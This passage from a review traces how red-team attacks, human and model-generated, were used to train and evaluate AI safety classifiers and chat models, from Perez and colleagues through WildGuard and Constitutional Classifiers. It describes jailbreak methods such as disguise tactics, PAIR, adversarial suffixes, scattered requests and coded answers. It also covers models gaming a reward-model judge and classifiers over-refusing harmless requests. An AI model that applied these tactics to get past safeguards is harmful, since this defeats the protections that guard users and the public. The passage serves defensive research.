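where the last term measures how far the generator's choice of words, $p$, has moved from that of the fine-tuned generator it started from, $p_0$. A lower $\alpha$ leaves the generator freer to pursue the reward. The last column of the table measures variety, as the share of three-word sequences that are unique.

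| Source of the questions | Replies judged offensive | Questions judged offensive | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 66.8% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 13.9% | 13.5% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.35$ | 27.7% | 19.5% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 42.3% | 18.9% | 23.3% |
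| Human attackers | 11.7% | 35.6% | 69.1% |

At $\alpha = 0.3$ the generator succeeded more than ten times as often as it had at the start, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Even if every question without that word had succeeded, nearly half of the successes would have contained it. A developer who trained on these questions would mostly be fixing the same weakness repeatedly. Later researchers changed the reward to encourage variety.

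Zero-shot generation had the lowest success rate, but its 500,000 questions still produced 18,444 failures, and these were much more varied. An attack generator's success rate is therefore a poor measure of its value to a developer who wants training data.

The human attackers in the last row were crowdworkers who had written opening questions for other chatbots. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the generator's questions were about as effective as theirs and nearly as varied, but they exposed different failures. About 84% of the offensive replies to zero-shot questions followed a harmless question, compared with about 26% of those to human-written questions.

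This limits how useful the failures are for training a safety classifier. A classifier that sees only requests would block many harmless questions if it learned to block every one that had led to an offensive reply. The failures are better suited to training the chatbot itself, or a classifier that also sees the chatbot's answers.

### A judge with a bias

The scoring classifier was a smaller version of Gopher, fine-tuned on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue conversations, in which crowdworkers had tried to draw offensive replies from chatbots. When Perez and colleagues used it to score both questions and replies, it flagged 3.5 times as many questions as replies. They traced this to the order of speakers in the training conversations. A person always spoke first, so the odd-numbered messages came from people trying to cause trouble and were 3.5 times as likely to be offensive as the even-numbered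 ones. The classifier had learned to treat a message's position as a sign that it was offensive. When the researchers put a greeting before each question, moving it to an even position, the share of questions flagged fell by a factor of 3.5.

That correction applied to the scores for questions. Most replies were harmless, so even a low false-positive rate could inflate the failure rate measured from the scores for replies. As a hypothetical example, suppose the chatbot's true failure rate was 2%, and the judge had 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. It would flag 1.8% of replies correctly and 1.96% wrongly. The measured failure rate would be about 3.8%, close to the 3.7% in the table, and more than half of the apparent failures would be harmless. This example shows why Perez and colleagues advised treating flagged replies as candidates for review if the judge raises many false alarms.

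Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because a question that triggers a false alarm from the judge gets the same reward as one that causes a real chatbot failure. The same classifier gave the reward and counted the successes, so the 42.3% success rate may include some questions that training favored because they fooled the classifier.

For some harms, a simple program could identify the harmful replies. To find leaked training data, Perez and colleagues searched the chatbot's replies for any 13 consecutive words that also appeared in its training text, and found matches in 1,709 replies to the zero-shot questions. In another test, a pattern-matching program found phone numbers in 3,206 of 100,000 replies. Checking replies this way is almost as easy and reliable as using photographs without faces to label a face detector's mistakes, but nobody can write such a program for offensiveness.

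Perez and colleagues mainly wanted to find failures before users did, but they also grouped the failures by topic, traced some to their source, and suggested repairs. One offensive joke, for example, appeared 546 times in the training text, and a developer could delete it before training the next model. Developers could also block certain phrases, add examples in which the chatbot rejects an offensive premise, or train it to give its bad replies a lower probability. The researchers also proposed training the attack generator and the target together, each against the latest version of the other, but left this to future work.

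### 38,961 attacks by hand

Anthropic collected attacks from people on a much larger scale than earlier projects had. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 crowdworkers held conversations with chatbots and tried to make them behave badly. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances to find a failure and gave the researchers a labelled comparison. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, or less than $2 per attack.

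Although the collection is large, about 80% of the attacks came from roughly 50 people. Some of them saved time by using a template and changing a word or two to produce another attack. The workers' pay depended on the number of tasks they completed, so they repeated themselves for much the same reason that attack generators did.

The collection also had gaps. Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks that asked for harmful computer code, although the models could write code. They themselves broke a model by asking it to play a malicious character, a kind of attack missing from the released data.

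People often disagreed about which attacks had worked. Three reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the conversations on a five-point scale. The kappa for agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker's own rating raised it to 0.55.

Ganguli and colleagues used the comparisons to train a preference model, which gives lower scores to more harmful replies. In rejection sampling, a chatbot wrote 16 replies and the preference model picked the two least harmful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the chatbot learned to write replies that the preference model scored highly. They report that chatbots trained this way became harder to attack as they grew larger. The evidence for that trend is the preference model's scores, which the chatbots had learned to raise. The attackers' ratings of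 their own success showed no clear trend with size.

Ganguli and colleagues released all 38,961 attacks and suggested that others could use them to build classifiers for harm or to automate red teaming. Anthropic began automating red teaming almost immediately. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a chatbot trained to revise its own harmful answers. The training used 42,496 human-written prompts from the same project, somewhat more than the number released, and 140,335 prompts that a language model wrote after seeing examples.

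The human-written attacks also reached safety classifiers indirectly. *BeaverTails* (2023) used prompts from the released collection as a basis for its dataset. According to *Granite Guardian* (2024), a small language model, Alpaca-7B, answered the prompts, and people labelled the answers in 14 categories of harm. *GuardReasoner* (2025) lists BeaverDam, a guard model trained on that dataset. BeaverDam therefore learned partly from topics that a few dozen prolific crowdworkers had chosen for attacking a different company's chatbots. The new answers and labels may have reduced the effect of those workers' habits, but they could not add requests that were missing from the prompts.

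### Synthetic examples as repairs

OpenAI trained its moderation classifier on real messages, selected by the loop described earlier, and on text written to fill the gaps. To measure how much the selection helped, Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 public examples and ran three rounds of training. In each round they scored 500,000 real messages and had annotators label about 2,000 of them. About 40% of the messages chosen with the classifier's help contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of messages chosen at random. Training on the messages chosen with the classifier's help also produced better results in every category than training on the random ones, by up to a factor of ten in rare categories.

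Selecting messages requires a first classifier and enough harmful messages to find, and OpenAI had neither for self-harm and graphic violence. Markov and colleagues therefore filled in templates with random details, asked GPT-3 to write matching texts, and labelled the results. They used other synthetic examples to correct mistakes the classifier had learned from its training data.

In one such mistake, the classifier flagged the phrase "all immigrants" by itself, because 17 of the 21 training examples from HateCheck that contained it were hateful. To find other overfitted phrases, Markov and colleagues deleted words from each flagged example, one at a time, until its score fell below 0.8. This cut the average example from 722 characters to 16. They estimated that about 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe. From the other 3%, they found that the classifier sometimes relied on punctuation,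 memorised whole examples or handled deliberate misspellings badly.

Employees who tried to break the classifier before release found more errors of this kind. It gave high hate scores to text with a hash sign, probably because many hateful training examples were tweets. It also reacted to words such as "black" when they described an animal or object.

To fix this, Markov and colleagues created examples that separated the misleading word from the harm. They wrote insulting templates and filled in either a group of people, which made the sentence hateful, or an object, which made it harmless. The resulting sentences resemble counterfactual pairs. The classifier couldn't predict the label from the insult or the group's name alone, so it had to learn how they combined.

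The table shows each classifier's area under the precision-recall curve on a test set of real traffic. This area summarises precision at all levels of recall. The first classifier trained on about 90,000 public examples. The second also had 69,000 curated synthetic examples, and the third had 60,000 labelled real messages as well.

| Category | Public data | With synthetic examples | With real messages too |
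|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The synthetic examples improved detection in most categories but worsened it for graphic violence. Real messages then improved it in every category, usually by much more, although there were fewer of them. The synthetic examples were useful for correcting particular errors but were a poor substitute for messages like those in the test.

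The quality of the generated examples also mattered. In a separate experiment, Markov and colleagues generated two examples for every labelled one they had. They labelled each new text according to the instructions used to generate it, without checking that it matched. Adding these examples made the classifier worse.

### A classifier inside the text generator

Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) also took labels from instructions in *ToxiGen*, with better results. They wanted to correct a bias in hate speech classifiers, which tend to flag harmless mentions of minority groups and miss hostile statements that contain no slurs. GPT-3 wrote 274,186 statements about 13 groups, roughly half meant to be toxic and half harmless. Only about 2% contained profanity or slurs.

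GPT-3 wrote most of these without any attempt to fool a classifier. For 14,174 of them, Hartvigsen and colleagues added a method called ALICE, which consults a classifier while the text is being written. A language model chooses each next word according to how probable it is after the words so far. ALICE combines that probability with the classifier's score for the text including the new word:

$$\text{score}(w_{i+1}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log p_{\text{LM}}(w_{i+1} \mid w_{0:i}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log p_{\text{CLF}}(w_{0:i+1})$$

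Here $w_{0:i}$ is the text so far, $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the language model's probability for the next word and $p_{\text{CLF}}$ is the classifier's probability for the class ALICE steers towards. The program keeps the ten best partial sentences at each step. Asking for toxic text while steering towards the harmless class should produce hard positives, and the reverse should produce hard negatives. ALICE can therefore produce both kinds of error in equal numbers, which neither Sung's loop nor Dinan and colleagues' attacks did.

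In a sample of about 9,000 statements, 59% of the toxic ones written with ALICE fooled the classifier, compared with 27% of those written without it. The difference was smaller for harmless statements, at 16% compared with 11%.

Steering can also change the true label, because the easiest way to make a toxic statement look harmless to a classifier may be to make it harmless. Hartvigsen and colleagues generated statements with and without ALICE from the same 62 toxic prompts, and annotators judged 40% of the ALICE statements toxic, compared with 68% of the others. In a larger sample, where the prompts were not matched, the order reversed, with 67% judged toxic with ALICE and 58% without. In both tests, annotators judged about a third or more of the statements labelled toxic to be non-toxic.

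Training on these noisy labels still helped. Hartvigsen and colleagues fine-tuned an existing classifier, HateBERT, and tested it on three collections of human-written text. Its area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance, rose from 0.60 to 0.71 on the first, from 0.60 to 0.67 on the second, and from 0.47 to 0.66 on the third, which Vidgen and colleagues' annotators had written to fool a classifier. On ToxiGen's own test statements it rose much more, from 0.57 to 0.96.

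This result probably differs from OpenAI's because the two classifiers had different starting points. HateBERT was close to chance on these tests, so even unreliable labels could improve it. Markov and colleagues already had a large set of carefully labelled examples, and they suspected that adding noisy ones had confused their classifier.

ALICE improved the classifiers less than its success rate suggests. HateBERT was trained either on ALICE's statements or on the same number that GPT-3 wrote without ALICE. Training on ALICE's statements gave slightly better results on one human-written collection, slightly worse results on another and clearly worse results on the third. A second classifier did slightly better with ALICE on all three. Both classifiers did best on text made in the same way as their training data. HateBERT trained on ALICE's statements scored 1.00 on new ALICE statements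 and 0.80 on those written without ALICE. When trained on statements written without ALICE, it scored 0.80 on ALICE statements and 0.95 on new statements written without it. GPT-3 wrote both sets about the same groups, so changing how words were picked was enough to affect the scores.

### Attack and retraining in turn

The joint training that Perez and colleagues had proposed appeared the following year. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, alternated between improving an attack generator and improving its target. They trained a chat model to resist attacks, rather than a separate safety classifier. Both models began as copies of the same 65-billion-parameter language model, and people supplied about 1,700 attacks to start the process. Each round had four steps:

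1. The attack generator writes new attacks that resemble the ones that worked in the last round.
2. The target answers them, and two reward models score each answer for safety and helpfulness.
3. If an answer scores low on safety, the generator trains on the pair formed by the old attack and the new one, so it learns to turn one successful attack into another.
4. If an answer scores high on both safety and helpfulness, the target trains on it.

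MART passes the target model's failures to the attack generator and trains the target on its own good answers, whereas hard-negative mining trains a classifier on its failures. The methods differ because a classifier needs only a corrected label to learn from a mistake, while a chat model needs a good answer to imitate. A target that failed every time would supply no good answers, so in the first round Ge and colleagues gave it an extra safety instruction to get more usable ones. They later trained the target to answer that way without the instruction.

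The table gives the share of answers that the safety reward model judged unsafe.

| Attacks | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks by the same writers | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Attacks collected by Anthropic | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| New attacks by the generator | | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

In the second round, the generator kept pace with the target. After that it fell behind, and by the fourth round it found too few successful attacks to continue. Viola and Jones's pool of photographs ran out of hard negatives in a similar way, but that pool was fixed, whereas a generator can in principle always write something new. Ge and colleagues thought further progress would need human attackers or other attack methods.

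They also asked people to judge the answers, because the target might have learned to score well on the reward model without becoming safer. On the held-out attacks, the rate of unsafe answers fell by 84.7% according to the reward model and by 53.7% according to people. People judged 17.2% of answers unsafe before training, fewer than the reward model flagged, and 8.0% after training, more than the reward model flagged.

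This reversal looks like overfitting to the judge, though two other results make that less certain. The reward model also flagged fewer of ChatGPT's and GPT-4's answers as unsafe than people did, and those models were not trained on its scores. On Anthropic's attacks, it still flagged more of the trained model's answers than people did (6.9% against 4.9%). The reward model may instead exaggerate the difference between safer and less safe models. Either way, the human figure is the better estimate of the gain, which is still large.

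Ge and colleagues compared their generator with a program that searches for a string of characters to append to a request so that the target complies. These attacks drew the most unsafe answers in the first round but lost much of their effect after the target trained on them once. Training on them gave less protection against attacks in ordinary language, probably because the odd strings were easy to recognise. *MTSA* (2025), which extends multi-round red teaming to longer conversations, uses MART as a baseline.

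### From selecting examples to generating them

Sung and Poggio's detector trained on a badly skewed selection of non-faces, but each one came from a real photograph. A generated attack may resemble nothing that a user would send. The usual correction for skew gives each example a weight, and for generated text the correct weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{u(x)}{q(x)}$$

where $u(x)$ is the probability that a user sends the message $x$ and $q(x)$ is the probability that the generator writes it. A developer can often compute $q(x)$ from the generator's word probabilities, but $u(x)$ is unknown. One way to estimate the ratio is to train another classifier to tell real messages from generated ones, which requires real messages.

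As a different remedy, Markov and colleagues trained their classifier to represent its training examples and unlabelled real messages so similarly that a second network could not tell them apart. When the training set had only public and synthetic examples, this raised the score for graphic violence from 0.093 to 0.507 and for self-harm from 0.086 to 0.296, but lowered it for hateful content from 0.551 to 0.476. Once the training set included 60,000 labelled real messages, the technique raised the score for self-harm only from 0.621 to 0.632. The technique was most useful when OpenAI had no labelled real messages, but labelling some improved the classifier more than the technique did.

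Unlike a face detector's false alarms, generated examples do not come with correct labels, so they need a judge. Perez and colleagues used a classifier, Hartvigsen and colleagues used the instructions given to GPT-3, and Ge and colleagues used a reward model. Each of these made errors that could enter the training data. The judge also limits which harms the generator can learn to find. Padmakumar and colleagues point out that a generator rewarded by a safety classifier may learn to elicit only profanity, even if the classifier recognises many other harms. Such a classifier may also miss harms that its training data hardly covered, such as malicious code. Padmakumar and colleagues instead had a language model write a separate marking scheme for each kind of harm, which widens the range of attacks but still relies on a model's judgement.

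A safety classifier changes the behaviour of the people it blocks, but these experiments do not measure how real users adapt, because the attackers were hired workers or programs. Perez and colleagues noted that outsiders need only one successful attack, while developers have to defend against all of them, and that attacks which work on one model often work on others. Developers also have advantages, because they can test without request limits, inspect the model and its training data, and repair failures before release.

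Sampling live traffic can reveal such changes, but slowly. When a user finds a disguise that works, the classifier gives their harmful messages low scores, and in OpenAI's loop only the random part of the sample can be expected to catch them.

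## 2024 to 2026: safety classifiers built on generated attacks

A developer can write disguised requests in advance and train on them, instead of waiting for new disguises to turn up in sampled traffic. Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023, was not yet trained this way, although later guard models have much the same form.

### Llama Guard

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 2 as a safety classifier. Its input contains the policy, written as a list of harm categories with descriptions, along with an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot, the conversation, and the required output format. Moderation services of the time, by contrast, each enforced one fixed policy and treated users' messages and chatbots' answers alike. Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe", followed by any categories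 violated, and the probability of that first word serves as its score.

To make the model use the policy rather than rely on the text alone, Inan and colleagues altered the policy in some training examples. Sometimes they removed categories that the example did not violate and kept the label. Other times they removed every category that it did violate and changed the label to "safe". A developer with a different policy can write it into the input, with two to four examples for each category. Inan and colleagues included safe examples among these and called them hard negatives.

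The training requests came from the human-written attacks that Ganguli and colleagues had released. Inan and colleagues kept only the first message of each conversation, which removed any attack that built up over several turns. They then had a Llama model write new answers, some compliant and some refusing, and had Meta's red team label everything. This produced 13,997 pairs of requests and answers, and they trained on three quarters of them. About half of the requests were safe, 3,915 concerned criminal planning, and only 89 concerned suicide or self-harm.

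*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) later showed that such models performed much worse on disguised requests. Llama Guard had an F1 of 70.5% on a mix of harmful and harmless plain requests, but 32.6% on requests disguised in the ways people use to get past safeguards. Its successor, Llama Guard 2, scored 85.6% and 46.1%, while GPT-4, with written instructions and no special training, scored 93.4% and 81.6%. Rao and colleagues defined harm somewhat differently from Meta, which may have lowered Llama Guard's scores on both tests but is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

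### Attack patterns from real users

Hired attackers tend to repeat themselves, as Ganguli and colleagues had found. Researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and two other universities therefore looked for disguises in the conversations of people whom nobody had asked to attack anything. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes how they searched WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chatbot conversations:

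1. They collected single-turn conversations in which OpenAI's moderation service flagged the request or the answer.
2. They sent each request to a lightly safety-trained chat model and kept those that drew an answer Llama Guard judged harmful. This left about 16,850.
3. They read about 200 of these and named 35 tactics.
4. GPT-4 separated every request into a plain request and the tactics that disguised it, and named any new tactics, such as hiding the harm in humour.

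The second step works much like the mining loop, because it keeps the requests that defeat a current model. It also misses the same kinds of examples. The collection leaves out any disguise that the chat model resisted and any that hid both the request and the answer from the moderation service.

The search found 105,438 uses of tactics, which formed 5,688 clusters. Requests in the collection used 6.3 tactics each on average, compared with 1.8 in a sample of 500 from one of Anthropic's public safety datasets.

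To generate a new attack, a program picks several tactics at random, and a language model uses them to rewrite a plain harmful request. Two small classifiers then discard rewrites that are off topic or no longer harmful. This filtering addresses a problem Hartvigsen and colleagues met, where steering a text to evade a classifier could make it harmless.

Recombining tactics mainly improved the variety of attacks. *WildTeaming at Scale* compares it with PAIR, a method in which a language model keeps revising an attack until it works. Against Vicuna, a small open chat model, PAIR found a successful attack for 94.3% of requests and recombination for 93.1%. The researchers also measured how often each method found one, two, three, four or five different successful attacks within 30 tries. Averaged over those five counts, the rate was 88.1% for recombination and 59.5% for PAIR. As in Perez and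 colleagues' experiments, this variety makes the attacks more useful as training data.

### Disguising harmless requests too

The researchers also applied the tactics to harmless requests. Their dataset, WildJailbreak, has four parts: 50,050 plain harmful requests, 50,050 plain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones or touch on sensitive topics, 82,728 disguised harmful requests and 78,706 disguised harmless ones. Each request comes with a suitable answer or refusal.

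They used this dataset to train a chat model to refuse by itself, rather than to train a safety classifier. The table shows the results of adding different parts of the dataset to the model's general training data. The last column uses jailbreak templates that other people had written.

| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests that succeeded | Disguised harmful requests that succeeded | Disguised harmless requests refused | Other people's templates that succeeded |
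|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% | 66.0% |
| All four parts | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Plain requests only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% | 43.7% |
| Disguised requests only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 16.0% |
| Harmful requests only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% | 36.7% |
| Disguised harmful requests only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 54.8% | 44.3% |

Training on plain requests gave little protection against disguised ones. Training on harmful requests alone stopped nearly all the disguised attacks, but the model then also refused more than half of the disguised harmless requests, apparently because it had learned to treat the disguise as a reason to refuse. Dinan and colleagues' classifier had similarly become less precise because all their new hard examples were harmful.

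Harmless examples also seem to have improved protection against unfamiliar attacks. When the training set included harmless disguised requests as well as harmful ones, the success rate of attacks using other people's templates fell from 44.3% to 16.0%. One possible explanation is that a model trained only on harmful disguises learns to recognise the style of the program that wrote them, which is little help against templates in another style. Adding harmless requests in the same style would force it to detect the harm itself. The experiment does not test this explanation directly, and the larger training set may have helped just because of its size.

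### WildGuard

Rao and colleagues used the same tactics to train WildGuard, a guard model that detects harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals. Its 86,759 training examples include 15,778 different disguised requests that are harmful and 15,750 that are harmless. Because these numbers are so close, the presence of a disguise barely helps predict the label. In real traffic, an elaborate disguise is probably some evidence of harm, and a classifier trained on this set will have learned to ignore it. That may lower recall somewhat, but it makes the classifier less likely to flag elaborate requests written for innocent reasons.

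GPT-4 checked the labels of the generated answers. In an audit of 500 examples, its labels matched the human annotators' majority label 92% of the time for harmful requests, 95% for refusals and only 82% for harmful answers.

Rao and colleagues based part of the training set on the classifier's mistakes. They trained an early version, examined its errors and found that it often misjudged answers that comply with a request but add warnings or caveats. They then used GPT-4 to write more answers of the kinds the classifier had misjudged. The mining loop of the 1990s instead added the misclassified examples themselves.

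They also retrained WildGuard several times, leaving out one source of data each time. The table shows the F1 for judging requests.

| Training data | WildGuard's own test, disguised requests | WildGuard's own test, all requests | Average of five public tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 85.5% | 88.9% | 86.1% |
| Without generated disguised requests | 77.1% | 84.4% | 84.6% |
| Without generated plain requests | 85.7% | 89.8% | 83.6% |
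| Without requests from real conversations | 84.6% | 88.7% | 83.9% |
| Without older human-written safety data | 84.5% | 86.8% | 84.8% |

Generated disguised requests, with their answers, made up almost half of the training set. Removing them lowered scores by 8.4 points on disguised requests from the same generator but by only 1.5 points on the public tests. Requests from real conversations made up about 2% of the set, yet removing them lowered scores by 2.2 points on the public tests overall and by 10.3 points on ToxicChat, which consists of real users' requests. Markov and colleagues had similarly found that 60,000 real messages improved their classifier far more than 69,000 synthetic examples. However, the public tests contain few disguised requests, so they probably understate the value of generated attacks.

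Rao and colleagues then placed WildGuard in front of a chat model with little safety training and sent it 2,000 disguised harmful requests. WildGuard cut the attack success rate from 79.8% to 2.4%, while Llama Guard 2 cut it to 53.1%. WildGuard caused only one refusal among 250 disguised harmless requests. However, the test requests came from WildJailbreak, so WildGuard had already trained on the same kind of recombined tactics.

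### From one attack to a thousand

Generating attacks in advance does not help with a tactic that nobody has thought of. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, assumed that some attacks would always get through and asked how quickly a classifier could learn to stop them. Their method resembles a vaccine programme more than a fortress:

1. Someone notices a successful attack.
2. A language model summarises the strategy behind it, then writes similar attacks aimed at other harmful goals. Peng and colleagues made 1,000 attempts for each strategy.
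3. The developer fine-tunes a guard model on these attacks and an equal number of harmless requests.
4. The developer resets the threshold so that the refusal rate stays about the same as before.

Peng and colleagues tested this with six attack strategies, three chat models and Llama Guard 2 as the classifier. After the classifier trained on variations of one attack per strategy, the success rate of new attacks using those strategies fell by 99.6% on average. It fell by 93.6% for altered versions of the strategies, such as ones that encoded the request differently.

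Adding all the generated variations cut the average attack success rate over both tests from about 12% to about 1.3%. Peng and colleagues had repeated the original attacks until the training sets were the same size, so longer training does not explain the difference. Using the strongest language model tried to write the variations, instead of the weakest, cut the success rate by about 40%, though the improvement was not steady as the models got stronger.

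One of the simpler defences tested on the same data had a language model write text patterns that match the attacks, then blocked any request that fitted one. It blocked the strategies it had seen almost as well as fine-tuning did, but it worked much less well against altered versions because the patterns had overfitted to the wording of the examples.

Peng and colleagues did not remove generated variations that were no longer harmful. One attack was meant to obtain instructions for a weapon, but its variation asked how to build a device that warns a community of emergencies. The classifier learned to treat this variation as an attack. A few such mislabeled examples did little damage in the experiment, perhaps because the harmless half of the training data balanced them.

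The effect on harmless users is harder to judge. Refusals of WildChat requests rose only slightly, but the harmless training requests also came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guard model probably became better suited to that collection. Anthropic had a less favourable result with Fable 5 in 2026, when its new classifier for blocking Amazon's technique also flagged more harmless coding requests.

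Rapid response also depends on someone noticing the attack. The benchmark assumes that the developer can recognise harmful answers after sending them, and that the classifier has already seen an example of the strategy behind every altered attack. Peng and colleagues think the method suits harms that require many exchanges, because the developer may have time to respond. It is much less suitable if a single answer could do serious damage.

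### Written rules and synthetic data

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) describes an Anthropic system that generates nearly all its harmful training examples from a written set of rules, called a constitution. The constitution lists forbidden topics, such as obtaining restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as school chemistry. The aim was to stop universal jailbreaks that would help someone without expertise through the many steps of making a weapon.

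The training data come from four sources:

- A language model without safety training writes requests and answers on every topic in the constitution. Another model removes accidental refusals.
- A program transforms these texts by translating them, paraphrasing them or applying known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once.
- In automated red teaming, a language model receives descriptions of known techniques and writes new attacks, which can run over several turns.
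- Contractors supply a large pool of ordinary harmless requests and answers.

In the automated red teaming, a model first outlines a whole conversation and then writes each part, which keeps the attacks long and complex. Attacks that succeed against a target system go into a pool, and the generator receives examples from that pool when it writes new attacks. This is close to the few-shot method of Perez and colleagues.

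Sharma and colleagues trained one classifier to read requests and another to read answers. The answer classifier has to work while the chat model is still writing, so it estimates after every token (a word or word fragment) whether the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. For an answer $t_{1:T}$ with label $y$, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\ p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

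The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, is the usual loss for predicting the next token, which limits overfitting. The second is the cross-entropy loss, summed over every point at which the system might stop the answer.

At the start of training, $p$ is simply the current score. It gradually becomes the highest score so far:

$$p = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_{T'}) + \omega \max_{\tau \le T'} \sigma(z_\tau)$$

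Here $z$ is the classifier's raw output, $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1, and $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during the first three quarters of training. Training on the maximum matches how the classifier is used, because one high score stops the answer even if later scores would have been low. Using the maximum from the beginning could make training unstable, since only the highest-scoring token would affect the weights.

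### Three thousand hours of attacks on a prototype

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. They estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

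None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The best report answered five questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports.

The prototype achieved this partly by blocking so much that it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. Thousands of hours of testing therefore measured the strength of a system unfit for ordinary use.

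Participants often exploited weaknesses in the grading rather than in the classifiers. Some rephrased a forbidden question until it was nearly harmless, and others asked for very long answers that mentioned enough of the right topics to score well. A programming error caused one apparent universal jailbreak by letting up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

The recorded attacks were also used to compare the system's parts. In a random tenth of the participants' queries, about 16% got a sufficiently detailed answer from a model without safety training, and about 14% from one with ordinary safety training. The request classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and both classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%. The starting rate was probably low because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the classifiers. A later version of the classifiers,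 covering the same subjects, let even fewer queries succeed and refused about 1.74% of traffic. But no participant had designed an attack against that version, so its true advantage is uncertain.

### A version with fewer false positives

For automated tests, Sharma and colleagues trained smaller classifiers on a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. They greatly expanded the list of permitted topics, used more training data and applied more kinds of transformation. They then tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and picked the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits:

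- At most 0.5 percentage points more false positives on multi-turn WildChat conversations.
- At most 5% false positives on single-turn WildChat requests.
- At most 5 percentage points more false positives on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful.

This controls errors on both ordinary and borderline requests. A threshold chosen from ordinary traffic alone can look safe because so few ordinary users ask about chemistry.

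The main test used 5,681 jailbreak attempts built with techniques and transformations not used in training. Some were entirely new, and some were designed to get around classifiers. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to under 5%. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude's website, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the chat model.

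False positives were much more common for chemistry questions. On real chemistry requests from WildChat, the classifiers blocked 3.4% on top of those the chat model itself refused. They flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. Larger classifiers usually made fewer of these errors at the same level of protection.

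At a fixed false-positive rate, classifiers caught more jailbreaks when Sharma and colleagues used a larger model, more training examples or more varied transformations. Larger request classifiers also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar attacks. This supports Ziegler's suspicion that the injury classifier was too small to learn much from the attacks it was trained on.

Adding synthetic examples of the permitted topics improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%, even though the classifiers already trained on a pool of ordinary harmless requests. Without harmless examples close to the boundary, a classifier gives high scores to many borderline harmless requests, so the developer has to raise the threshold and more attacks get through. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues also reduced false positives by finding topics that one version blocked too often, adding them to the permitted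 list and retraining. This is hard-negative mining by topic, where one mistake can lead to thousands of new examples. Anthropic took a similar approach when it rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier in 2026.

### How much automated red teaming contributed

The system that reduced jailbreak success from 86% to under 5% used no data from automated red teaming. Sharma and colleagues left that data out because the harmless requests that came with the generated attacks were too similar to the forbidden topics and made the training data noisier. The classifiers still trained on generated attacks in a broader sense, since the transformations apply known jailbreak techniques to synthetic requests, but no program had searched for attacks that defeated a particular system.

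The bug bounty prototype used automated red teaming, and Sharma and colleagues report that this improved the classifiers. They give no figures, and none of their published experiments removes only this source of training data, so how much it contributed to the prototype's success is unknown. When the training data included generated attacks, the attacks and the harmless requests added to balance them usually made up less than 2% of the examples. Even a small share of the training data can matter, as WildGuard's real conversations show.

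Sharma and colleagues report that many attacks counted as successful drew a harmful answer that didn't address the original question, and that training on these attacks made the classifiers worse. Classifiers trained on every successful attack also blocked too many harmless requests. The team therefore had a model compare each answer with one from an unprotected model, and kept the attack only if the two answers shared much of the same information. They also added a nearly equal number of harmless questions about dangerous subjects. These questions were probably the hardest part to get right, because they had to be close enough to the forbidden topics to teach the classifiers the boundary while remaining harmless.

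### Judging the whole exchange

A year later, Cunningham and colleagues described two kinds of attack that the separate classifiers had missed. One scatters pieces of a harmful request through a longer text and has the chat model put them together. The other makes the model answer in coded language that looks harmless when read without the request. Such attacks can make the model's answers worse. On difficult science questions, one reduced its accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, but another reduced it only to 49%, so an attacker might find a version that reduces it even less.

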